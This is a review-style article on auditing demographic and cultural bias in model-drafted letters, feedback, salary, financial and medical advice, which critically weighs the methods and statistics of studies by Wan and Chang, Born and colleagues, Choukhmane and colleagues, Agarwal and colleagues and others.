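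GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B wrote biographies, reference letters and student reviews of professors, which closely resemble performance reviews. The 5,400 prompts gave each person's race, gender, name and occupation or department, but no career history. All three models wrote more agentically about men than about women, measured as the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. In GPT-3.5's reviews of White professors, this difference was 5.6 points higher for men than for women. Black women received the least agentic reviews from both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

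Instructing models to avoid such bias had inconsistent effects. It reduced Wan and Chang's overall bias score for Llama 3 from 57 to 34 but raised Mistral's from 46 to 57. In GPT-3.5's reviews of White professors, it reversed the gender gap, making reviews of women 16.8 points more agentic than reviews of men.

Llama 3 8B had the worst overall score of the three models, but it showed no gender differences in Rickman's care summaries. One likely reason is that those summaries were based on detailed records. A model given only a name and a job has to make up the other details, and it can draw on stereotypes to do so.

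Another comparison in the same study supports this explanation. Wan and Chang report that models write more gender-biased letters than people do. They could not find a public collection of human letters, so their "human" baseline consists of letters that models wrote from full biographies in 2023. The comparison therefore can't show how models differ from people, but it suggests that letters based on a biography have a smaller gender gap than letters based on a few labels, although the two sets of letters also came from different models.

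The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks, because the bias score is the variance between groups. Any random variation raises that score, as it does Lukk's average gap.

All of these letters come from old models. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) lists another study of letters, by Kaplan and colleagues, that also found more agentic terms for men, but it too used GPT-3.5. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5.0. The model wrote letters for fictional applicants to orthopaedic surgery training from 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in name and pronouns, and the study compared the letters on 28 categories of words and four summary measures. With 30 pairs, a test can reliably detect only gaps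 of about half a standard deviation or more, and correcting for 32 measures would raise that threshold, so an audit of this size could easily miss a gap like the one in the 2023 letters.

### Summaries that become less predictable

Changing the name could also make a text more erratic without making it consistently better or worse. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tests for this in résumé summaries. It first swaps names within a group, such as one Asian man's name for another, and measures the change in the summary's subjectivity (how far its wording expresses opinion instead of fact). These swaps provide a baseline that the letter studies lack, and the largest 5% of the changes count as extreme. The paper then swaps names between groups and counts how often the change is that large.

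With GPT-4o mini, swapping Asian women's and Hispanic men's names produced extreme changes in how subjective the summaries' wording was 5.3% of the time, hardly more than the baseline. With a Gemma model, swapping Asian men's and Hispanic women's names produced extreme changes 9.9% of the time, about twice the baseline. But those changes split almost evenly between the two directions (5.1% and 4.8% of the summaries), so neither group consistently got more subjective wording.

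An average would not show this gap in tone, but the gap could matter to an applicant, whose one summary might be among the extreme ones.

### Feedback to students

When a model addresses a person directly, the protected attribute belongs to the reader, which changes what counts as better treatment. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), an audit of automated feedback on writing, cites research showing that human teachers, particularly White ones, tend to overpraise minority students and withhold substantial criticism for fear of appearing racist. A sentiment score would count such feedback as favourable, even though the student learns less from it.

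*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) compared essay feedback from six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It requested feedback again on 300 unchanged essays to measure how much the feedback varied by chance. Cues that only implied gender changed the feedback more than explicit statements of gender did, much as *ImplicitBBQ* found for stereotyped answers. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B responded to both kinds of cue. Feedback after male cues was more abstract and used more academic vocabulary. The effect of this difference in tone on students is hard to predict, because academic wording may signal respect for a pupil's ability or may be harder to follow.

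### Career advice without refusals

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues tested whether users get equally confident advice once a model has agreed to help. They wrote 30 requests about career development and put a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each. Eight versions of this sentence covered every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B answered in a fixed format of about 120 to 150 words.

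Neither model refused any request, but their tone differed between some groups of users. GPT-4's hedging averaged 0.40 for older US-born women, 0.73 for younger US-born men and 0.77 for younger immigrant men. The differences between the women and each group of men had p-values of 0.012 and 0.033. Llama's replies to older immigrant women were less positive than its replies to younger immigrant men (p = 0.047), but its hedging did not differ significantly between groups.

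Amiri-Margavi and colleagues define hedging as a rate per 100 words, but the published averages are probably hedges per reply. Each is a multiple of 1/30 after rounding, as the average of 30 whole numbers would be, whereas rates from replies of varying length would not follow that pattern. If the averages are per reply, GPT-4 used 12 hedges in 30 replies to older US-born women and 22 in 30 replies to younger US-born men, a difference of one hedge for every three replies.

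Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of eight identities on four measures, which makes 112 tests per model. Between five and six of these would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this. Correcting for only the 28 comparisons of hedging would require a p-value below 0.0018, and none of the reported p-values is that low. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory.

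They also collected only one reply to each version of each request and did not measure a noise floor. Their paired test does allow for random variation across the 30 requests, so this is a smaller problem than the number of comparisons. Still, a second set of replies would have been easy to collect and would have shown whether the same groups stood out again.

The most suggestive pattern is by age. GPT-4's averages work out to 81 hedges in 120 replies to the four younger identities and 57 in 120 replies to the four older ones. Llama's work out to 38 and 37. An auditor could test this single contrast on new requests and also check where the hedges occur. The fixed format asked for example phrases that the user could say at work, and "could" is on the list of hedges, so a suggested line such as "Could we discuss my goals?" would count as caution by the model.

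GPT-4 gave young men the more tentative advice, which is the opposite of what you would expect from the letters. It may have been responding to their age and presumed lack of experience rather than their sex.

### When the prompt asks for a tailored message

The direction changes again when models are asked to persuade. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 for short messages promoting either fossil fuels or clean energy. Each message had to appeal to women or men of a given age and US region, using an assigned theme such as patriotism or health. Each model wrote 440 messages, half aimed at women and half at men.

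These prompts contain explicit instructions to tailor the message, so any difference between the messages is partly due to the model following instructions, as when it mentions grandchildren to older people. The audit can show which assumptions a model uses when it tailors, and whether it changes only the subject matter or also how forcefully it argues. It doesn't show whether the model would treat the same two people differently without that instruction.

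To measure force, Islam counted words that express certainty, such as "will" and "must", and words that hedge, then calculated

certainty = (certain words − hedges) ÷ (certain words + hedges)

The score runs from −1 for a message with only hedges to 1 for a message with only certain words. For all three models, it was higher in messages to men than in messages to women: −0.06 against −0.19 for GPT-4o, −0.18 against −0.32 for Llama and −0.14 against −0.26 for Mistral. A broader index, which adds commands and the choice of active or passive-sounding verbs, was significantly higher for men with GPT-4o and Llama but not with Mistral, whose messages to women contained more commands.

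The consistent result on certainty depends on a questionable list of words. Islam counts "can" as a hedge, so a message to women in the south-western United States that ends with the rousing slogan "Together, we can power progress" gets the lowest possible certainty score. A message to older men that ends "Shall we?" gets the highest, because "shall" is on the list of certain words. The models may therefore have written more "together, we can" slogans for women, which would mean they emphasized joint effort more, not that they expressed less confidence. Counting "can" separately would show whether this explains the result.

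Other differences are easier to interpret. Llama's messages to women were more formal, and words such as "kind" and "caring" were more common in messages to people over 65. The figures on age and warmth are tentative because they come from a smaller set of 48 messages without regions or themes.

### Medical answers and the people who judge them

Omar and colleagues reviewed 24 medical studies published up to July 2024, and 22 reported bias. They warn that journals are less likely to publish null results. The studies also cover very different tasks, including image generation and classification by older models, so the total is weak evidence of how models write about patients.

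Two of the studies show that results depend heavily on what is measured. Amin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simplified radiology reports to different reading levels depending on the patient's stated race. Hanna and colleagues found no significant racial differences in how positive or subjective GPT-3.5's health-related texts were. *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* (2025) measures both readability and sentiment in discharge instructions that four models wrote for 100 hospital visits by patients with HIV, with the patient's race changed each time. These measures can detect a difference in tone but not a missing fact, such as when the patient should come back.

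Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, wrote 84 pairs of questions that a doctor might ask about a dying patient. The questions in each pair differed in the patient's age, ethnicity, diagnosis or a combination of these. For example, one pair asks whether to prescribe opioids to a patient in severe pain, who is 30 in one version and 90 in the other. GPT-4o answered each question once in July 2024, and three palliative care doctors assessed every pair.

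In 91% of their assessments, the doctors said that the two ideal answers should not differ. Most of the actual answers had a similar structure but differed in content, so doctors would have received different information depending on which patient they asked about. The most common concern was that an answer might lead to someone being denied treatment, resources or information.

How many of the pairs were biased is much less clear. On average, each doctor found bias in 26% of them. At least one doctor did so in 57% of pairs, but a majority did in only 15%. Suppose that each doctor had flagged 26% of the pairs at random, without reading them. At least one would then have flagged

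1 − 0.74³ = 59%

of the pairs, and two or more would have agreed on about 17%. The real figures are almost the same, so the doctors barely agreed on which pairs were biased. Akhras and colleagues themselves report poor agreement and suggest that the grading instructions or the doctors' different backgrounds may explain it.

The doctors also knew which patient each answer was about. They needed to know this to judge whether the answers were appropriate, but it may have made ordinary variation look like bias, as it did for the grader model in OpenAI's study of user names. GPT-4o ran at temperature 0 and gave only one answer per question, so we can't tell how much its advice would have changed after a harmless rewording.

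Some of the patients also differed in more than demographics, because Akhras and colleagues treat diagnosis as part of identity. They compare patients who have cancer with patients who have dementia, heart failure, liver failure or kidney disease. This is reasonable because people with these other illnesses often have worse access to palliative care. But kidney disease affects which opioids are safe, so an answer that changes with the diagnosis may be correct. The pairs that differ only in ethnicity are the cleanest test. The doctors found bias in 34% of assessments of these pairs, the highest rate for any single characteristic, although the differences between characteristics were not statistically significant.

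## Do drafts give people different starting points, and do readers follow them?

A draft can also treat people unequally in what it tells them to ask for, such as the sum in a letter about pay or the requests to put first when negotiating a job offer. Whether this leads to unequal outcomes depends on whether models suggest different figures or priorities to different people, whether a figure already in the prompt influences the model's suggestion more for one group than for another, and whether people follow the suggestions they get. Several audits show that models suggest lower figures to women. There is much less evidence on the influence of figures in the prompt, and few experiments have given people biased suggestions and recorded what they did.

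### Salary targets and bargaining priorities

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked models 86,000 times for advice on negotiating a job offer. They began with 6,000 open-ended requests, based on what mid-level and senior professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during courses at two American universities. Each request gave the user's gender, age (35 or 45) and job (marketing manager, information systems manager or management consultant). They deliberately included little else about the candidate, which left the model free to fill in the rest.

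Men got a higher salary recommendation in all six combinations of age and occupation. The average difference was $2,408, with a 95% confidence interval from $2,097 to $2,720.

The replies also listed other things to negotiate. Standard items such as health insurance and pensions came up about equally often for women and men, but 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave were in advice to women. Advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of those of stock options. These percentages don't measure how common the mentions were. The 80% figure for childcare support would be the same whether it came up for 40% of women and 10% of men or for 4% and 1%.

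### From open-ended replies to a ranked list

Born and colleagues used a set of rules to extract 139,151 raw terms from the 6,000 replies, about 23 per reply. Many were different wordings of the same thing, so the researchers used embeddings to group terms with similar meanings and checked the groups by hand. They then drew up a list of 25 negotiable terms from the resulting categories.

They then ran a structured audit with 80,000 queries, 20,000 each to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This time only a first name and matching pronouns signalled the candidate's gender. Each model had to recommend a target salary and a salary range, and rank all 25 terms by priority.

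Working in this order spared the researchers from guessing which topics might differ, because the models' replies supplied the list. They also registered their hypotheses before collecting the new data, so a pattern that arose by chance in the open-ended replies would probably not have appeared again. The table compares the results for four of the terms.

| Term | Share of open-ended mentions in advice to women | Odds ratio in the ranking (above 1 = higher priority for women) |
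|---|---|---|
| Parental leave | 69% | 2.26 |
| Wellness programmes | 68% | no significant difference |
| Stock options or equity | 39% | 0.61 |
| Severance package | 36% | 0.73 |

Of the 25 terms in the ranking, ten ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programmes, which the open-ended category combined with mental health support, showed no significant difference. The largest difference was for remote or hybrid work, with an odds ratio of 2.32. At that ratio, a model that put remote work in the top half of the list for 50% of men would put it there for about 70% of women.

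The ranking can't show whether the model would have raised childcare unprompted, because the model has to place it somewhere on every candidate's list. The ranking also turns even a slight preference into a difference in rank, which helps explain why 24 of 25 terms differed significantly with 80,000 queries.

All four models recommended higher salaries to men than to women. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude. The average gap was $5,820, but Claude accounts for most of it, since these figures imply that the other three models averaged about $2,500. Born and colleagues put more weight on the consistent direction of the gap than on its average size. The models also recommended wider salary ranges to men. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

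These gaps are much larger than the gap of about $360 that Neplenbroek and colleagues found when the cues were real earlier conversations. Names and pronouns signal gender far more clearly than most conversations do, which may explain some of the difference. Born and colleagues also gave the models very little else to base a salary on.

### Caregivers and breadwinners

To test whether the priorities followed a stereotype, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults to rate each of the 25 terms from −10 (strongly associated with a traditional breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a traditional caregiver). They then compared these ratings with how much more importance the models gave each term for men than for women. The rank correlation was −0.71, so the more people associated a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women. The confidence interval is wide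 (−0.86 to −0.45) because the calculation has only 25 data points, no matter how many queries each one is based on.

The models may be predicting what women and men tend to want. Women may value flexible hours more on average, and a coach who knew this might mention them sooner to women. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has expressed no preference is discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They also cite research by Jalal suggesting that women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms differ less when people can see how much those terms reduce their long-term pay.

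That reply is stronger for salary than for the other terms. A woman loses nothing by hearing about parental leave, unless it displaces something she would have valued more, and some women will want the list they get. A lower salary target for the same job is much harder to defend as personalisation. She could not detect the difference herself in either case, because she never sees the advice an otherwise identical man would have received.

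### When test scores look fair and salary advice does not

The same model can look even-handed on one task and biased on another. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) first told four models to answer multiple-choice exam questions as a particular kind of person, such as a woman, a Black person or a refugee. Of 720 comparisons between personas, only two remained significant after correction. When they asked the models to mark a user's answers instead, the models accepted answers, including wrong ones, more often from women than from men wherever the difference was significant.

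The user then asked four models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus) what salary to request for a job in Denver. The jobs covered five fields at junior and senior level. With 30 replies for each combination, 111 of 400 comparisons between personas were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The models often suggested lower salaries to women than to men, and mostly suggested lower salaries to refugees than to expatriates.

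Sorokovikova and colleagues also tested a deliberately extreme pair. They combined the traits with the highest average salary recommendations into a "male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee". The man got significantly higher recommendations in 35 of 40 comparisons. However, "expatriate" may suggest a transferred executive and "refugee" someone with no local work history, so a model might recommend different salaries for reasons unrelated to ethnicity or sex.

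The models could reply only with a dollar figure, so this was a scoring task. The open-ended study by Born and colleagues is better evidence that a pay gap also appears when the model writes out its advice.

### Financial advice in India

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) collects 31,734 pieces of financial advice that GPT-4o wrote for invented people in India. The profiles varied in gender, age, education, employment and place, and some included a caste category. They left out how much money the person had, so the model had to estimate the person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice.

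In 702 matched pairs that did not mention caste or district, the model assumed that men started with total resources of 264,700 rupees on average and women with 165,400, so men had 60% more. After the advice, the averages were 386,900 and 263,600 rupees, and men had 47% more. About four fifths of the final difference in rupees existed before the model gave any advice. The advice added more rupees for men but a larger percentage for women.

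The averages also overstate the typical gap, because a few wealthy profiles dominate them. The model gave 70-year-olds average starting wealth of about 699,000 rupees and 25-year-olds about 14,000. The median man started with only 8% more than the median woman and finished with 20% more. The gap in median monthly income after the advice was larger, at 18,000 rupees for men and 10,000 for women.

Mahajan reports that naming the person's district reduced the average gap after the advice from 123,300 rupees to 5,500, and concludes that the model relies more on gender when it lacks geographic information. But everyone in the district profiles was 25, while people in the other profiles ranged from 18 to 70. Among 25-year-olds, the medians for men and women after the advice differed by 5,000 rupees without a district and by 10,000 with one. The average gap was probably smaller with districts because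 those profiles left out older, richer people.

Caste also made a large difference. India's official categories include Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which cover historically disadvantaged groups, and a General category for everyone else. After the advice, average resources were lower than for the General category by 72,600 rupees for Other Backward Classes, 114,000 for Scheduled Castes and 113,100 for Scheduled Tribes. The model treated profiles with no stated caste much like General profiles. It mentioned government schemes in 34% of replies to General profiles, 71% for Scheduled Castes and 74% for Scheduled Tribes. Some of that difference may be helpful, since certain schemes give these groups priority. It is harder to justify assuming that one person has less wealth than another when both have the same education and job.

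Whether the advice itself differed depends on how it was measured. Keyword counts for topics such as insurance and risky assets hardly differed between women and men. In a grader model's ratings, however, men more often got advice about investing and starting businesses, and women more often got advice about saving, community support and basic financial literacy. The keyword counts may be too crude, because they treat "equity" the same in a recommendation as in a warning. But if the grader was told which reply was for the woman, it may have read stereotypes into ordinary variation, as OpenAI's first grader did. Human reviewers agreed with the grader in 97% of 200 cases, but this is weaker support if they also knew which reply was for the woman.

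### What people write, and what the model adds

All these audits use requests that researchers wrote. Women and men may ask for financial advice differently, and the model may respond to those differences as well as to gender. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects. They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and request advice on spending and investing. GPT-5.2 answered in prose, and a second model converted its advice into figures, such as the percentage of savings to hold in diversified stock funds.

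About 83% of the prompts did not reveal the writer's gender. To these the researchers added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random, so that half the women's prompts came with a man's label and half the men's with a woman's. They then estimated

change in recommended share = β_D × (a woman wrote the prompt) + β_S × (the label says "woman") + other terms

The other terms control for age, income and employment. The recommended share was 0.96 percentage points lower when a woman had written the prompt and 0.54 points lower when the prompt was labelled as a woman's, each with the other held fixed. A counterfactual audit would detect only the effect of the label, which is about a third of the combined difference of 1.5 points.

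Labels stating that the user was Black, Asian or White had no significant effect. Choukhmane and colleagues warn that safety training may target this kind of explicit statement, and that names or dialect might give a different result.

The gender effect is far too small for a user to notice. When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the recommended share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, 12 times the effect of the label. Repeating only the conversion from text to figures gave a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so most of the variation came from the advice itself. Choukhmane and colleagues also cite an audit by Foltyn and Olsson, who found an average gender gap of 1.8 points across 33 models.

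Whether putting a lower share of money in stocks is worse depends on the person. Stocks have usually earned more than safer investments over long periods, but someone who may need the money soon has good reason to hold fewer of them.

### Does a figure in the prompt pull harder for some people?

Users often include a number in their request, such as their current salary or a sum that a friend suggested. In a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% for those who had seen 10 and 45% for those who had seen 65. The strength of an anchor can be expressed as

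pull = (average answer after the high anchor − average answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the pull is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 0.36. A pull of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and a pull of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchor did.

To find out whether an anchor affects groups differently, an auditor has to vary identity and the anchor together. Suppose a user wants a letter asking for a pay rise and mentions that a colleague suggested a particular sum. The auditor prepares four versions, for a man and a woman with a low and a high suggestion, and records the sum in each draft. These results are invented:

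| Colleague's suggestion | Sum in the man's draft | Sum in the woman's draft | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $6,000 | $5,800 | $200 |
| $12,000 | $10,800 | $8,200 | $2,600 |

The pull is 4,800 ÷ 8,000 = 0.6 for the man and 2,400 ÷ 8,000 = 0.3 for the woman. The high suggestion has less effect on the model when it comes from her. An auditor who tested only the low suggestion would have found almost no gap between the two.

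The auditor should assign the suggestions at random and choose a source that carries little information about the right answer. A current salary is unsuitable because it is evidence of what the person could earn. The auditor also needs many drafts, because the audit measures a difference between two differences, which takes about four times as many drafts to detect as a simple gap of the same size.

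### One half of the design: names with and without a figure

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) came close to this design. The researchers asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person, using 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or White people, and repeated each request 100 times. Different versions of the prompt gave no details, a description, or a description and a relevant figure. In the purchase scenarios, the user asked how much to offer the person for a bicycle, car or house, so a lower answer was worse for that person. In another scenario, the model estimated a candidate's chance of winning a seat on Chicago's City Council. The table shows the average answers for Black and White names.

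| Scenario | No details (Black / White) | Description only (Black / White) | Description and figure (Black / White) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
| Car | $16,410 / $18,718 | $8,175 / $8,199 | $12,315 / $12,461 |
| House | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |
| City Council | 43% / 43% | 43% / 43% | 45% / 52% |

For purchases, the figure was the item's estimated market value, and including it removed nearly all of the gap. The model seems to have applied a standard discount, offering about 79% of the stated value for the bicycle, 82% for the car and 90% for the house, which leaves little for a name to influence. Similarly, the models in the pain audit copied the patient's own rating when they had one. A description without a figure almost closed the gap for the car but opened one of nearly $27,000 for the house. In some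 replies, GPT-4 wrote that it assumed the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

The City Council result was the opposite. Adding the fact that the candidate had raised $300,000 increased the estimated chance of winning by nine points for White names but only two for Black names. The gap appeared only when the model had this figure.

However, a campaign fund is evidence about the candidate's chances rather than an arbitrary anchor. Salinas and colleagues also compared the model's answers with and without one figure, not with a high and a low figure, so their results don't measure how strongly a figure pulls the answers for each group. The model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, could reply only with a number.

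### The other half: random anchors without identities

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a random score below 4, labelled as an earlier rating. This lowered the average ratings of seven of the eight models, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. An instruction to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the effect in the case where they tested one.

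In the cases that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely, adding the random earlier rating shifted the model's answers, but changing it from one low value to another had little further effect. An auditor who compared only a low anchor with a high one might therefore miss an effect that comes from mentioning any figure. The crossed design needs a third version of each prompt with no figure.

The prompts did not mention anyone's race or sex. Neither this experiment nor the one by Salinas and colleagues varied both identity and the size of an anchor, and neither measured the result in drafted text. Separate evidence that names and anchors each matter does not show whether an anchor matters more for some names.

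### Readers who can check the advice

If a draft gives someone a worse starting point, the harm depends on whether they correct it. In a court project in Los Angeles, readers did fairly well under favourable conditions. A court can issue a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a debt lawsuit, but it must first check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed such cases, some with a GPT-4.1 assistant and some without. For each requirement, the assistant recommended a verdict with a short explanation and quotations from the case files.

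Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time. They accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes. For most of the legal requirements, students and assistant together were more accurate than either alone. Worledge and colleagues designed the quotations to help students catch mistakes, because earlier research had found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice.

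They also put names associated with different races and sexes into 155 case files. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This is reassuring about the assistant, but it also means the students had no known bias to resist.

Even a careful reader might not have resisted an unfair salary target. A student can check a claimed payment date against a bank statement, because the mistake is visible in a single file, but someone who gets a salary target has nothing comparable to check it against. The figure may be reasonable in itself and unfair only because someone else would have received a higher one.

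### Readers who get biased advice

Other experiments have given people advice that really was biased. In *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making* (2022), Adam and colleagues asked clinicians and members of the public whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without advice, the participants' choices showed no bias by race or religion. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged a risk of violence, their choices stayed unbiased.

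*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson and colleagues, found something similar in hiring. People who screened applicants without advice, or with unbiased advice, chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

These two experiments are the best evidence that biased output can produce biased decisions. But in both, the participants were deciding about somebody else, and the advice amounted to a clear recommendation for or against. A user who gets a slightly lower figure in a letter about their own pay has more reason to question it, but the difference is smaller and so harder to notice. Adam and colleagues' comparison also suggests that wording matters. A draft containing "I am asking for $95,000" is closer to a recommendation than a list of typical salaries, so it may have more influence,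 although their experiment did not test drafts.

There is some evidence that people follow AI advice about their own affairs. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a study by Moss and colleagues, which found that customers of an AI investment adviser act on its recommendations. Born and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which found that biased writing assistants can change what people think about social issues. A co-writing experiment with Indian and American participants found that AI suggestions can also change how people write.

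### From a suggested figure to a pay gap

For salaries, the steps from draft to outcome can be written as a product:

gap in pay = gap in the advice × share of it that users carry into their request × share of the difference in requests that reaches the final offer

Suppose that users carry over 40% of the gap in the advice and that employers' offers reflect 30% of what users carry over. The average gap of $5,820 in the structured audit would then become about $700 a year, ranging from about $190 for Llama to about $1,900 for Claude. Only the gap in the advice comes from data, and the 40% and 30% are guesses. Born and colleagues measured neither share, but they point to decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect its result, which makes it unlikely that either share is zero.

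For investments, Choukhmane and colleagues use a simulation to estimate the effect of following the advice. They calculate that prompts written by women would lead to about $60,000 less wealth at age 60 than prompts written by men, a difference of 4.1%. This assumes that people follow the advice every year of their working lives. It also reflects everything that differs between the prompts, so the gender label alone would presumably account for only part of it. The simulation shows how a small difference could accumulate, but it doesn't estimate how much smaller the effect would be if some people ignored the advice or changed their minds.

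The priorities that models suggest do not fit into such a product. A woman who negotiates for remote work instead of stock options may end up with less money but a job she prefers.

An experiment could measure the missing shares directly. Researchers would generate two letters for each participant's real job, one written for a woman and one for a man, and put the participant's correct name on both. Each participant would receive one of the two at random, edit it, and use it in a negotiation with a trained recruiter. Half the women would start from the letter written for a man, so the researchers could separate the draft's influence from other differences between women and men. The sum in the edited letter would show how far people follow the draft, and the recruiter's final offer would show how much of the difference between the drafts reaches their pay.

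## Whose cultural norms does a draft assume?

An experiment that compares letters written for women with letters written for men will miss any fault the letters share. Every counterfactual audit has this limit because it measures only differences between outputs. If a model follows one culture's conventions in every letter, the audit will find no difference and the model will get a perfect result.

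Suppose an employee in Chicago and another in Osaka each ask a model to write an email requesting three days' leave at short notice. Both get the same draft, so the flip rate is zero and every similarity score is 1. The draft says that missing a friend's wedding is "truly not an option for me" and does not apologise. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) points out that expectations about politeness and directness vary between cultures. Japanese employees tend to soften a request to a superior more than Americans do, so the draft suits the employee in Chicago better.

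Suppose the drafts for Chicago and Osaka each have 7 apologies, hedges and other softening phrases per 100 words, while people in Chicago would have used 7 and people in Osaka 11. The audit compares the drafts only with each other, so it gives a difference of 0, even though the draft matches local custom in Chicago and falls 4 short of it in Osaka. Testing more pairs would not reveal this gap.

### Looking outside the pair

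To find a cultural default, an auditor has to compare the model's output with something outside the model. The most direct comparison is with writing by members of each group. *Research Borderlands* (Bhatt, August and Antoniak, 2025) measured the conventions of different research communities in human-written papers and found that models tended to make writing more uniform when adapting it for another community. Wan and Chang found that suitable human-written letters are scarce. An auditor can also ask people to judge the drafts. In *PragAlign* (2026), native Chinese and Japanese speakers judged matched versions of the same replies, each in their own language.

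Auditors can also change the country or language of the request and see whether the draft changes. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had three models write emails to a boss for nine situations, once from an English prompt and once from a Japanese one. They translated the Japanese drafts into English and counted markers of "high-context" style, which is indirect and careful not to impose on the reader. The table shows the average number of markers per 100 words.

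| Model | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.57 | 8.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.02 | 11.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.65 | 11.89 |

All three models adapted their email conventions to the language. The choice of model also mattered, since Claude's drafts from English prompts had more markers than GPT-5.5's drafts from Japanese prompts. The table cannot show whether the models adapted enough, because that again requires comparing the drafts with what people write.

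Naming a country in the prompt does not always bring a model's answers closer to that country's values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT models' answers to questions about values resembled those of people in Western countries when the prompt mentioned no culture. Naming the culture failed to improve the match, or made it worse, for 19% to 29% of countries and territories. Those were survey answers, which may not predict how a model drafts a letter.

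A default can also mix several countries' customs. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) asked models where a user came from without giving them any hints. The models mostly declined to guess, but when they did, they most often named the United States. Yet when they had to give a temperature or distance, they mostly used metric units, which Americans seldom use.

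### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

The most direct test of a default's effect compares people who write with a model and people who write without it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, each of whom had lived in only one country. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote unaided.

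All participants wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Whenever writers with the assistant paused, it suggested up to ten words in grey, which they could accept by pressing Tab. The instructions to GPT-4o did not mention the writer's country. The first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, the first festival was always Christmas, and the first celebrity was almost always Western.

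| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier's accuracy on writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier's accuracy on writer's country, leave emails | 82.9% | 60.0% |

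Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the assistant made Americans more productive than it made Indians, but this holds only per accepted suggestion. The assistant cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, and the two savings did not differ significantly. Indians accepted more of the suggestions they saw (25% against 19%), and more of their final text came from the model (53% against 42%). The researchers then divided each writer's speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians scored lower, with a Cliff's delta of 0.27. (Cliff's delta is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the reverse chance.)

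At the same writing speed, this measure falls when someone accepts more suggestions. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, one who accepts four suggestions scores 0.10 and one who accepts five scores 0.08. The result therefore does not show that the suggestions helped Indians less.

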